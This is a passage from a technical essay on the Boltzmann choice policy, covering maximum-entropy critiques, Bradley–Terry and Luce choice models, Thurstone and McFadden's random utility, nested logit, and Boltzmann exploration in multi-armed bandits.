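Caticha replies that the two forecasts come from different states of knowledge. An observer who uses an average reward, even an unknown one, must already know that reward matters to the choice. That observer should start by giving the middle option a probability below 1/3. Someone who knows nothing has no reason to single out average reward. With a three-sided die, for example, relabelling the faces changes which one the same procedure makes unlikely.

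This removes the contradiction, but it also means that learning an average isn't enough to get from the uniform forecast to the Boltzmann one. That requires a prior belief about β, which maximum entropy with a known mean doesn't provide. Shalizi, citing Seidenfeld's demonstrations, rejects the claim that the method is always compatible with Bayesian updating. Uffink adds that compatibility depends heavily on how one turns data into constraints.

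### Only exponential families

Shalizi's main complaint as a statistician is that maximum entropy with known averages produces only exponential families, distributions in which the log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed quantities plus a constant. Many distributions in real data aren't of that kind. For example, the combined choices of Boltzmann choosers with different values of β generally don't follow a Boltzmann policy. Suppose half the customers of a café choose at random (β = 0) and half choose with β = 5. Overall, they choose the worst, middle and best options with probabilities of 0.167, 0.170 and 0.663, for a mean reward of almost exactly 1.5. The worst and middle options are about equally popular, but a Boltzmann policy with these rewards can produce that only when β is close to 0, which would make the best option about equally popular too.

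Defenders of maximum entropy can add constraints. *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* points out that the disputed die has probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 if the observer knows that the squared number of spots averages 4.5, as well as knowing the average number of spots. That is true, but these two averages are enough to determine all the probabilities of a three-sided die without maximising entropy. The letter lists how to choose constraints systematically as an open problem.

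Shalizi attributes the difficulty to a difference between physics and data analysis. A physicist measures a few totals and can't see individual molecules, but an analyst normally has every observation. Reducing those observations to one average assumes that nothing else in the record matters. Maximum entropy suits the restaurant owner who knows only the average bill much better than one who has kept every order.

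### Splitting an option in two

The forecast also depends on how the observer counts the options. Suppose the option worth 2 is really two identical options, each worth 2. Nothing has happened to the person's behaviour, and the mean is still 1.5. With x = exp(β), the weights for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are now 1, x and 2x², and the mean requires

(x + 4x²) / (1 + x + 2x²) = 1.5

which simplifies to 2x² − x − 3 = 0, so x = 1.5. The weights become 1, 1.5 and 4.5, which add up to 7.

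| Reward | Three options | Best option split in two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.116 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 3/14 = 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 9/14 = 0.643 |

More strikingly, β falls from 0.834 to 0.405, so the same average now seems to come from someone about half as responsive to reward. With two copies of the best option, choosing at random gives an average closer to 1.5, so a smaller β is enough to reach it.

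The standard repair is a base measure μ, a set of weights that describes the options before reward comes in. The observer maximises −Σ p log(p/μ) and gets

π(a) ∝ μ(a) exp(β r(a))

Giving each copy half the weight of an ordinary option restores the original probabilities and the original β. But the base measure μ is also the forecast for someone with β = 0, which can't be determined from the average reward. Two identical jars on a shelf should probably count as two options if an inattentive shopper grabs whichever is nearest, while a pizza listed twice on a menu by mistake should count as one. We can build that judgment into μ, but μ doesn't justify it. Economists met a similar difficulty in the red bus/blue bus problem.

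Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give an even simpler case. With no information, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that an object is colourful. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and the observer treats each of these as a separate yes-or-no property, the probability becomes 7/8. They then show that the problem extends beyond maximum entropy. Any method that ignores irrelevant information and never depends on how the situation is described yields essentially no conclusions beyond those that follow by logic. For the three options, it follows only that the worst has a probability between 0 and 0.25, so anyone who wants a single forecast has to accept some dependence on the description.

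We can use the forecasting game to choose the description. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, argues that considering how the forecast will be used avoids the problem in many cases. A forecaster scored by log loss on the exact option, with the copies told apart, should use the probabilities from the split. One whose log loss depends only on the reward obtained should use 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. We can then decide how many options to count by asking what the forecast is for, which is usually an easier question.

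### Forecasting a choice and making one

All four arguments apply to someone who lacks information about a choice, which is not the position of the person making it. A restaurant that knows only a diner's average satisfaction may sensibly assign a probability of 0.116 to the diner ordering the worst dish, but that gives the diner no reason to order it about one visit in nine. The diner knows the rewards, and always ordering the best dish yields a reward of 2 per visit instead of 1.5.

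Grünwald and Dawid prove the general result in terms of losses: when the probabilities of the outcomes are fixed, the best randomised decision does no better than the best definite one. Even the forecaster in their game announces one definite set of probabilities rather than choosing at random, and the randomness those probabilities describe is someone else's.

The arguments also don't explain why a chooser would aim for a mean of 1.5. The forecaster uses that number as evidence, but a diner who aimed for it would be deciding to settle for less. Randomising can help against an opponent who anticipates one's moves, or when the chooser still has something to learn, and an agent may also have reasons to value entropy itself. Those reasons have to come from the agent's situation or goals, because the argument for a maximum-entropy forecast doesn't supply them.

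## Bradley–Terry, Luce and McFadden: the same formula in the theory of choice, 1952 to 1977

Statisticians, psychologists and economists also reached the Boltzmann policy from assumptions about choice, without appealing to an observer's ignorance. These assumptions are claims about the chooser, so evidence can count against them.

### Paired comparisons

A taster who samples many roasts in a row soon struggles to tell them apart, but can usually say which of two is better. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives this kind of fatigue as a reason to present food in small batches. The statistician then has to turn a pile of pairwise preferences into a single scale. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed giving each item a positive strength w, with

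P(item 1 preferred to item 2) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

so that an item with twice the strength of another wins two comparisons in three.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used this formula in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929) to rate chess players fairly when some pairs had met more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, remarks that Zermelo simply asserted the formula, and that the researchers of the 1950s may not have known his paper. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, still in use today, are based on the same model.

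To see the Boltzmann policy in it, write each strength as exp(β r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(β r₁) gives

P(item 1 preferred to item 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

which is the logistic function of β(r₁ − r₂). The log-odds are β(r₁ − r₂) itself. In the example with options worth 0, 1 and 2 and an average of 1.5, β is 0.834 and each extra unit of reward makes an option 2.303 times as likely. The option worth 2 therefore beats the option worth 1 with probability 2.303/3.303, or 0.70, and beats the option worth 0 with probability 0.84.

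### Fitting a taste test

Bradley analyses a test in which tasters compared four variations of one product, called A to D here. Nobody compared C with D.

| Pair | Observed preferences | Fitted by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 28 to 112 | 24.1 to 115.9 |
| A and C | 15 to 39 | 17.3 to 36.7 |
| A and D | 23 to 34 | 24.5 to 32.5 |
| B and C | 46 to 17 | 43.7 to 19.3 |
| B and D | 47 to 11 | 45.5 to 12.5 |

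The fitted column comes from maximum likelihood, the method that earlier gave β for a known reward scale. Here the rewards are unknown too, so the quantities to estimate are the products vᵢ = β rᵢ. If item i won Wᵢ comparisons in total, and i and j met nᵢⱼ times, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

Σ Wᵢ vᵢ − Σ nᵢⱼ log(exp vᵢ + exp vⱼ)

where the second sum runs over pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to vᵢ to zero gives

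Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ P(i preferred to j)

At the best fit, then, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 28 + 15 + 23 = 66 comparisons, and its fitted wins also add up to 66, apart from rounding. The same holds for B's 205 wins, C's 56 and D's 45, although the fitted wins for every individual pair are off by a few.

A computer can solve these equations by repetition. Zermelo's procedure, as *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) sets it out, starts from any convenient strengths and keeps replacing each one by

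Wᵢ / Σⱼ (nᵢⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ))

until they settle. Bradley says that about ten rounds usually give four decimals. Scaled to add up to 1, the strengths of A, B, C and D are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Taking logarithms and setting A to zero gives rewards of 0, 1.57, 0.75 and 0.28 at β = 1.

The model places all four products on one scale, so it also predicts the result of the comparison that nobody made: C would beat D 62% of the time. It uses three free numbers to describe five observed pairs, so it could have fit badly. Bradley's test of fit gives 2.02, and a correct model would give about 2 on average, so the test shows no sign of a poor fit. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits food and consumer tests well. When it doesn't, one product often has a characteristic that the others lack.

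As with a single β, an unbeaten record means that no finite estimate maximizes the likelihood. If B and C had won every comparison with A and D, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap between the two groups' rewards grew.

### Wins as the known averages

The equation for Wᵢ sets an expected value equal to an observed one, as Jaynes's constraint on the mean does, and it leads to a maximum-entropy result. Give every pair its own unknown probability pᵢⱼ that i wins. Then maximise the total entropy of all the comparisons, subject to each item's expected wins matching its actual wins. With a multiplier vᵢ on the wins of item i, the derivative with respect to pᵢⱼ is zero when

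log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = vᵢ − vⱼ

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Joe (1988), in *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons*, is the usual reference for this result, though Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to a 1986 paper by Henery. In Jaynes's problem the observer knows the rewards and the method supplies β. Here the observer knows only how often each item won, and the multipliers supply the rewards as well, already multiplied by β.

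The objections to maximum entropy also apply here. A product that won 66 comparisons may not have had an expected total of 66, and Hamilton and colleagues warn that a finite record can be a biased guide. Maximizing entropy given the win totals also yields the logistic curve only if the entropy is Shannon's. Joe shows that the main alternative to Bradley–Terry, which uses the normal distribution, is also a maximum-entropy model. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, replace Shannon's entropy with another function and get a third model, based on the Cauchy distribution.

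Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber found a route in 1963 that doesn't mention entropy. They required that the number of wins should contain everything the record can tell us about an item's strength. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing all three results leaves everyone with one win, so the two cycles must be equally likely:

P(A beats B) P(B beats C) P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) P(C beats B) P(A beats C)

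Rearranging this gives the odds of A against C as the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. Log-odds therefore add along a chain of comparisons, which is possible only if each is a difference between two values on a common scale.

That requirement suits a league table. Hamilton and colleagues give an example with five teams that each play the others once. D's only win is over E, and E's only win is over A, one of the two leaders. Because D and E have one win each, Bradley–Terry gives them the same strength, 1.00, compared with 7.57 for each leader. But in a taste test, nobody has agreed in advance that only the number of wins should count.

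### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom for menus of any size. It requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to be the same whatever else is on the menu, a property usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. At β = 0.834 the three options have probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If the worst option is removed, the ratio between the other two must stay the same, so each is divided by their total, 0.884. This gives 0.30 and 0.70, the same probabilities that Bradley–Terry gives for the pair.

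Luce's axiom by itself implies that each option has a fixed strength, and that its probability of being chosen from any menu is its strength divided by the total strength of the options on that menu. The choice probabilities on the full menu can serve as the strengths. The axiom doesn't determine how strength depends on separately measured reward. A person who chooses among rewards of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 may obey the axiom, with strength equal to reward instead of exponential in it.

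The exponential needs a second assumption, that the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference in reward. Write the ratio for a difference of x as ψ(x). Pitis gives the short proof. If a is better than b by x, and b is better than c by y, then a is better than c by x + y. The ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

ψ(x + y) = ψ(x) ψ(y)

If one unit of reward multiplies the probability by 2.303, two units must multiply it by 2.303², and half a unit by √2.303, or 1.52. The same reasoning determines ψ at every fraction. Since better options are more likely, ψ is increasing, so its values at the fractions determine its values everywhere else. Therefore ψ(x) = exp(βx), with β = log ψ(1).

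These assumptions rule out the other entropies that survived Shore and Johnson's axioms. Suppose a designer adds a bonus for variety equal to a multiple of 1 − Σp², chosen so that the best policy for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 has probabilities of 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. The best option is then 1.75 times as likely as the middle one. Removing the worst option without changing the objective makes the probabilities 0.375 and 0.625, which lowers the ratio to 1.67 and violates IIA. Pitis cites a general result from 2015, by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, that Shannon's entropy is the only bonus satisfying IIA among those that sum a concave function of each probability.

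Pitis uses IIA as a requirement on agents, which is practical because a designer can add or remove options without recalibrating the rest. Testing whether IIA describes people takes evidence from several menus, and few datasets contain them all. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) therefore works out what the rule implies for whatever collection of menus an analyst has.

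### Why pairs leave room for Thurstone

The proof needs three options. With two, there is no second ratio to multiply by. ψ then only has to satisfy ψ(−x) = 1/ψ(x), which means that the two probabilities add up to 1, so any increasing curve with that symmetry works.

Louis Thurstone had proposed such a curve in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which dealt with judgments of things like weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. People judge the same pair differently on different occasions, so Thurstone supposed that a person's reaction to a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person prefers whichever specimen produces the stronger reaction. He defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. They can be correlated, since a judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens. In the simplest version they are uncorrelated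 and equally large, and the probability of preferring one specimen is the cumulative normal curve evaluated at a multiple of the difference between the two typical values.

For most pairwise data the two curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose both models give the better item a 0.70 probability of winning when the gap is one unit. At two units, Bradley–Terry gives 0.841 and Thurstone's model gives 0.849. Even if the first probability were known exactly, it would take more than 8,000 comparisons at the wider gap for this difference to reach two standard errors. Bradley reports that the models give very similar results in practice, and prefers the logistic one mainly because it has more extensions. The models differ clearly in how often they predict upsets at wide gaps. At six units, the worse item wins about one comparison in 150 under Bradley–Terry, but only about one in 1,000 under Thurstone's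 model.

A good fit to pairwise data is therefore weak evidence for the exponential form. This also applies when the pairs are chatbot replies and the fitted rewards are used to train a language model.

### Reward plus Gumbel noise

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used a version of Thurstone's idea to build a statistical method for studying choices such as where to live. In this approach, known as random utility, each option has a reward the analyst can model plus a random part the analyst can't see, such as the effect of the chooser's mood that day or a meeting across town. The chooser knows both parts and always takes the option with the highest total.

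The Boltzmann policy follows if the random parts are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, for which

P(noise ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

Write w(a) = exp(β r(a)) for the strength of option a, and W for the sum of all the strengths. The chance that the total for option a is at most t is

exp(−w(a) exp(−βt))

Multiplying these chances together for all the options gives the chance that even the highest total is at most t:

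exp(−W exp(−βt))

Option a wins with a total of t if its own total is t and every other total is lower. The density for a total of t is the derivative of the first expression, β w(a) exp(−βt) exp(−w(a) exp(−βt)). Multiplying it by the chance that all the others are lower gives

β w(a) exp(−βt) exp(−W exp(−βt))

which is w(a)/W times the density of the highest total. The factor w(a)/W is the same for every t, so adding up over all values of t leaves it as the probability that a wins. That is the Boltzmann policy.

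In this derivation β sets the size of the noise, whose standard deviation is 1.28/β. A chooser with a low β may be consistent but have many reasons that the analyst doesn't observe. In that case β reflects how much the analyst knows about the chooser's reasons, so "rationality parameter" is a misleading name.

The entropy bonus can also be read as the average noise of the chosen option, if we shift the noise so that its overall average is zero. The chosen option's total, reward plus noise, then averages (1/β) log W, the log-sum-exp formula. For three songs worth 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1, that is 2.41. The chosen song's reward averages 1.58, and its noise averages the remaining 0.83, which equals the entropy of the choices. The listener gets this 0.83 by playing each song on the days when it appeals most. Choosing at random with the same probabilities would earn only 1.58 on average.

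Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh for why the noise might be Gumbel. Thompson and Singh modelled a sensation as the combined effect of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, it is approximately Gumbel for many common distributions of stimuli, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. The argument shows that Gumbel noise is possible, but too little is known about the stimuli in most choices to say whether it is likely.

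Yellott (1977) proved that only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom, and with it IIA, when there are at least three options and each option's total is its reward plus independent noise from a common distribution. For choices between two options, Yellott found other distributions that also satisfy the axiom exactly.

Choices can follow Bradley–Terry exactly for every pair of options and still violate Luce's axiom when there are three, so pairwise data alone can't reveal the violation. This happens, with noise that isn't added to the reward, if a diner's enjoyment of three dishes varies from day to day, following independent exponential distributions with averages of 1, 2 and 4, and the diner orders whichever appeals most. Between any two dishes, the choice follows Bradley–Terry with the averages as strengths, so the third dish is twice as likely as the second. With all three on the menu, the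 probabilities are 0.105, 0.286 and 0.610 instead of the 0.143, 0.286 and 0.571 that Luce's axiom requires, and the third dish is 2.13 times as likely as the second.

Yellott also showed that a weaker condition than IIA is enough to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a café offers k identical cups of each drink instead of one. It seems reasonable that the chances of choosing tea, coffee or milk should stay the same. If every cup has its own noise, the drinker now compares the best cup of each drink. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by (log k)/β. The shift is the same for every drink, so the choice probabilities don't change.

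### Red bus, blue bus

IIA gives implausible predictions when only one of the options is duplicated. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that runs on the same route at the same time. IIA keeps the ratio of car to red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three options gets a probability of 1/3. The predicted probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color. A more sensible prediction would keep the car at 1/2 and give each bus 1/4.

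The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and the version with buses became the popular one. In random utility terms, the problem is the assumption that the noise is independent across options. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, makes the blue bus attractive too. The model instead draws the second bus's noise independently, which gives the traveler another chance to find a bus attractive.

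Pitis gives a version for language models. A model chooses among eleven candidate answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann policy gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the other answer gets 9%. Changing β doesn't change these probabilities, because the rewards are all equal. Adding paraphrases of an answer therefore makes its content more likely to be chosen, even though the content is no better.

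This is again the problem of splitting an option in two. A base measure that gives each paraphrase a tenth of the usual weight would solve it here, but equal weights are awkward when the copies are only similar or when one is much better than the rest. If nine of the ten paraphrases were useless, the good one would still have only a tenth of the usual weight.

### Nested logit

McFadden's nested logit model, from 1978, groups similar options into nests and divides the choice into two stages. Within nest k, the options follow a Boltzmann policy with their own parameter βₖ:

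π(a | nest k) ∝ exp(βₖ r(a))

The value of the nest is the log-sum-exp of its members,

Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖ r(b))

and the probability of choosing the nest is proportional to exp(μ Vₖ), where μ governs choices between nests. If μ equals every βₖ, the two stages combine into the ordinary Boltzmann policy. If μ is smaller than βₖ, the members of the nest compete mainly with one another.

If the ten paraphrases are in one nest, the distinct answer is in another, and all the rewards are zero, then the distinct answer has a weight of 1 and the ten paraphrases together have a weight of 10 raised to the power μ/βₖ.

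| μ/βₖ | Combined probability of the ten paraphrases | Probability of the distinct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A lower ratio μ/βₖ means that the members of a nest share more of their noise. In random-utility terms, the correlation between two members' noise is 1 − (μ/βₖ)², so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. As the correlation approaches 1, the value of the nest approaches the reward of its best member, so in the limit adding worse paraphrases, including the nine useless ones, makes no difference.

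IIA still holds within each nest, but generally not between options in different nests. If the commuter's buses form a nest with a ratio near zero, adding the blue bus halves the probability of taking the red bus and leaves the probability of taking the car unchanged.

To use the model, someone must specify which options belong together. The rewards don't contain that information, but choices from different menus can. Pitis suggests checking whether the log of the ratio between two options' probabilities changes when other options are added or removed. If a new blue bus takes most of its passengers from the red bus, the two buses probably belong in one nest. If it takes them from the red bus and the car in proportion to their previous shares, the ordinary Boltzmann policy was adequate for that menu.

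## Boltzmann exploration since 1989: when the parameter trades exploration against exploitation

In the models of Luce and McFadden, the chooser already knows how good each option is, but a learner often has to try an option to find out. In the 1989 thesis that introduced Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning, Christopher Watkins suggested putting the learner's current estimates into the Boltzmann formula in place of the true rewards. This method is known as Boltzmann exploration, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1998 textbook helped make it standard.

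### Bandits and regret

Researchers usually study exploration in the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. It has K arms, and each gives a random reward with its own fixed mean, which the learner doesn't know. In every round the learner picks one arm and sees its reward, but not the rewards the others would have given.

Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, apply Boltzmann exploration to medicine. Their simulations used data from a 2001–2002 trial of two drugs for opioid addiction, in which 59 of 77 in-patients did well on one drug and 8 of 36 on the other. An algorithm assigned 360 simulated patients to the drugs in order of arrival and received each result two weeks later. On average, 239 patients were treated successfully with Boltzmann exploration, compared with 154 under ordinary randomisation. However, an even split at the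 trial's success rates should give about 178, so the true advantage may be smaller.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always picking the best arm. If Δ(a) is the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of arm a, the regret after T rounds is

R = Σ Δ(a) × (expected number of rounds in which the learner picks a)

A learner that keeps picking a worse arm at a constant rate has regret proportional to T. In 1985 T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no learner that does well on every bandit problem can keep its regret below the order of (log T)/Δ, and several algorithms achieve that rate. Problems with a smaller gap Δ are harder because the learner needs more tries to tell the arms apart.

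Boltzmann exploration picks arm a in round t with probability

π(a) ∝ exp(βₜ r̂(a))

where r̂(a) is the average reward that arm a has paid so far and βₜ may change from round to round.

### When choosing at random pays

Suppose a diner's usual restaurant always serves meals worth 0.5. A new restaurant's meals are either all worth 0.8 or all worth 0.1. The diner thinks these are equally likely, so they estimate the value of a meal there at 0.45, and one visit will reveal the true value. The table gives the expected total reward for two diners who follow the Boltzmann formula, one with β = 10 and the other with β = 100.

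| Situation | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One meal left | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Ten meals left | 5.98 | 5.04 |
| Ten meals left, new restaurant known to be worth 0.45 | 4.81 | 5.00 |

With one meal left, the diner can't use anything learned from visiting the new restaurant, so the lower β only reduces reward. The same is true in the last row, where there is nothing to learn and mean reward rises with β by the variance identity. The lower β gives more reward only in the middle row. So β trades exploration against exploitation if the estimates are uncertain and the learner can use what it learns in later choices.

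For there to be a trade-off, the information the learner gets must also depend on its choice. An investor who sees every share price each evening doesn't have to buy a share to follow its price. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies intermediate cases, in which picking one arm also reveals the rewards some neighbouring arms would have given, so the learner needs fewer deliberate tries.

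Even in the middle row, β = 10 is far from ideal. A diner who tried the new restaurant first and then always went to the better one would average 6.30. The diner with β = 10 may put off the first visit, and after it still chooses the usual restaurant about 5% of the time even when the new one has turned out to be better. A learner should therefore start with a low β and raise it as the estimates improve.

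This is also why Abdel Sadek and colleagues deny that Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β is a model of exploration. Such a learner's regret keeps growing in proportion to time even after it has nothing left to learn.

### How fast β has to grow

If the mean rewards of two arms differ by 0.1 and β is fixed at 10, the learner picks the worse arm with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%, even when its estimates are exact. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is about 269.

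Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, work out how fast β must grow to avoid this (they write it as η). They too begin with exact estimates, which isolates the cost of needless randomness. The probability of picking the worse arm is then

1 / (1 + exp(βₜ Δ))

The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. To keep the regret down to the order of (log T)/Δ, this probability therefore has to fall about as fast as 1/(Δ² t). Setting exp(−βₜ Δ) equal to 1/(Δ² t) gives

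βₜ = log(t Δ²) / Δ

With a gap of 0.1, β is 23 at round 1,000 and 46 at round 10,000. If the learner uses β = 0 before round 100, when the formula gives a negative number, its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 44.

### Getting stuck on the worse arm

Real estimates start out poor, and a learner with a high β acts on them as if they were right. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that if β stays above 2 log t from the first round, regret grows in proportion to T on some bandit problems. At round 10,000 that threshold is 18, well below the 46 needed for the gap of 0.1.

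Their proof uses two arms. The worse one pays exactly 0.5 every time. The better one pays 1 with a probability slightly above one half, say 0.6, and otherwise pays 0. Suppose the learner tries each arm once and then follows the schedule βₜ = 4 log t. There is a 40% chance that the better arm's first payment is 0. The estimates are then 0 for the better arm and 0.5 for the worse one, and the second estimate is exactly right and will never change. The first can change only if the learner tries the better arm again, and the probability of that in round t is

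1 / (1 + exp(βₜ/2)) = 1 / (1 + t²)

The chance of going back is 1 in 10 in round 3, 1 in 17 in round 4 and 1 in 10,001 in round 100. It shrinks so quickly that the learner has a 68% probability of never going back. The probability that it gets stuck on the worse arm permanently is therefore 0.4 × 0.68, or 27%. From this alone, it loses an average of 272 in reward over 10,000 rounds, slightly more than a learner with exact estimates loses with β fixed at 10.

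The same calculation explains the threshold. With βₜ = 2 log t, the chance of going back in round t is 1/(1 + t), and these chances add up to infinity, so the learner is certain to go back eventually. With any larger multiple of log t, the total is finite, so the learner may never go back. A learner whose β stays at 10 retries the better arm after about 150 rounds on average, but because its β is fixed, it never settles on that arm.

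The theorem concerns schedules that are too high from the start, so it need not apply to one that begins low. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule that holds β at 1 for the first 16eK(log T)/Δ² rounds and then switches to log(tΔ²)/Δ, which gives regret of order K(log T)/Δ². They call this schedule nonmonotone and say that any monotone schedule is suboptimal. But the schedule never decreases, so their theorems rule out less than they say. The main difficulty is that the learner has to know the gap and the number of rounds in advance, and a learner who knew the gap would already know a good deal about the arms. The exploration phase is also very long. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, it takes up about 120,000 of a million rounds, and for a run of 10,000 rounds the formula gives a phase of about 80,000.

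### Why tuned versions do well

These results seem to conflict with practice. Kuleshov and Precup compared six algorithms on bandits with 2 to 50 arms, running each for 1,000 rounds and repeating every test 1,000 times with new mean rewards between 0 and 1. Boltzmann exploration with a fixed temperature had the lowest regret in most settings. When the rewards were very noisy and there were ten arms or fewer, it came second to a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which picks the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried more often.

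They had, however, chosen the best temperature separately for every setting. Their results for ten arms, converted from temperature to β, show how much this helped:

| Standard deviation of rewards | Regret at β = 1,000 | Regret at β = 100 | Regret at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| 0.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 112.6 | 101.9 | 87.9 |

The best β falls from 1,000 to 20 as the rewards get noisier, and using 20 where 1,000 is best multiplies the regret by almost five. A learner facing a new problem has no such table to choose β from.

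The algorithms also began with an estimate of 1 for every arm, the highest possible mean. At β = 1,000, an arm whose estimate is just 0.01 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked, so the learner hardly ever explores by chance. It probably tries new arms because most arms' estimates fall once they are tried, which leaves the untried arms with the highest estimates. This is a form of optimism about the unknown, as in UCB, and depends little on the Boltzmann formula.

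Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues ran a harsher test, with ten arms, a gap of 0.01 and a million rounds. Some versions of Boltzmann exploration did reasonably well with a lucky choice of parameters. When the experimenters set the best arm's first 5,000 rewards to zero, every standard version failed to identify that arm, while UCB recovered. An arm that pays out half the time would never produce 5,000 zeros in a row by chance, so the experiment is better read as a test of whether an algorithm can correct a bad start than as an estimate of how often it needs to.

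### Taking uncertainty into account

The trouble arises because a single β applies to every arm. An average of 0.4 from one try and an average of 0.4 from a thousand tries get the same probability, although only the first is worth checking. The simplest fix is to force some exploration. Gupta and colleagues alternate short phases of trying every arm equally often with much longer phases of Boltzmann exploration, in which β grows like √t. They prove regret of order K(log T)^(1+α) for any α > 0 the designer chooses. The rate is good, but the bound also contains a constant that depends on the gap. For a gap of 0.1, with both of the algorithm's exploration settings at 1, that constant exceeds 2^4000, so the guarantee is not useful for any feasible run. Their experiments are better evidence for the method, since very small amounts of forced exploration worked well in them.

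Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead give each arm its own β. Their starting point is that a Boltzmann choice is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise to every estimate and taking the highest total, as in McFadden's model. They then shrink the noise as an arm accumulates tries, so that the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

r̂(a) + C Z(a) / √N(a)

where N(a) is the number of times it has tried arm a, Z(a) is fresh Gumbel noise and C is a constant that should match the spread of the rewards. This amounts to a separate β of √N(a)/C for each arm. The probabilities no longer follow the Boltzmann formula, or any other simple one, but a computer can draw from them easily.

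In the example where the learner got stuck, C would be 0.5. Once the learner has tried the steady arm many times, that arm's noise is close to zero. The better arm gave a reward of 0 on its only try, so its estimate is 0.5 below the steady arm's, and its noise is 0.5 Z. The learner therefore tries it again when Z, a standard Gumbel draw, exceeds about 1, which happens about 31% of the time. This chance doesn't shrink as the rounds go by, so the learner soon returns to the better arm.

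The regret of this method is at most of order (log T)²/Δ for each worse arm, compared with (log T)/Δ for UCB. It is also at most of order √(KT) log K regardless of the gaps, which grows more slowly with T than UCB's √(KT log T). With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 930 over 10,000 rounds, only slightly less than the 1,000 that a learner would lose by always picking the worse arm. But in the ten-armed experiment, the method did about as well as UCB, and slightly better at some settings, even after the 5,000 zeros.

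A Bayesian alternative keeps the Boltzmann formula and changes the number in the exponent. O'Donoghue, in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, averages exp(β × reward) over everything the learner believes possible, takes the logarithm and divides by β. If the learner's belief about an arm's mean is a normal distribution centred on r̂(a) with standard deviation s(a), the result is

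K(a) = r̂(a) + β s(a)²/2

and the learner follows a Boltzmann policy over these values, hence the name K-learning. For example, let one arm have an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another an estimate of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 10, ordinary Boltzmann exploration picks the second arm 27% of the time. The K-values are 0.5125 and 0.6, so K-learning picks it 71% of the time. If further tries bring its standard deviation down to 0.05 and leave the estimate at 0.4, the probability drops back to 27%.

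In K-learning, β can grow quickly without the learner getting stuck, because the bonus for a rarely tried arm grows with β. O'Donoghue raises β roughly like √(t/log t). For two arms whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, that gives about 33 at round 10,000, well above 2 log t. An arm tried only once would by then have a bonus of about 4, on a scale where mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. The regret, averaged over problems drawn from the learner's prior, is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every problem, and it depends on the prior being reasonable.

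Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, add the information that the learner expects to gain from an action directly to the exponent:

π(a) ∝ exp(β r̂(a) + I(a))

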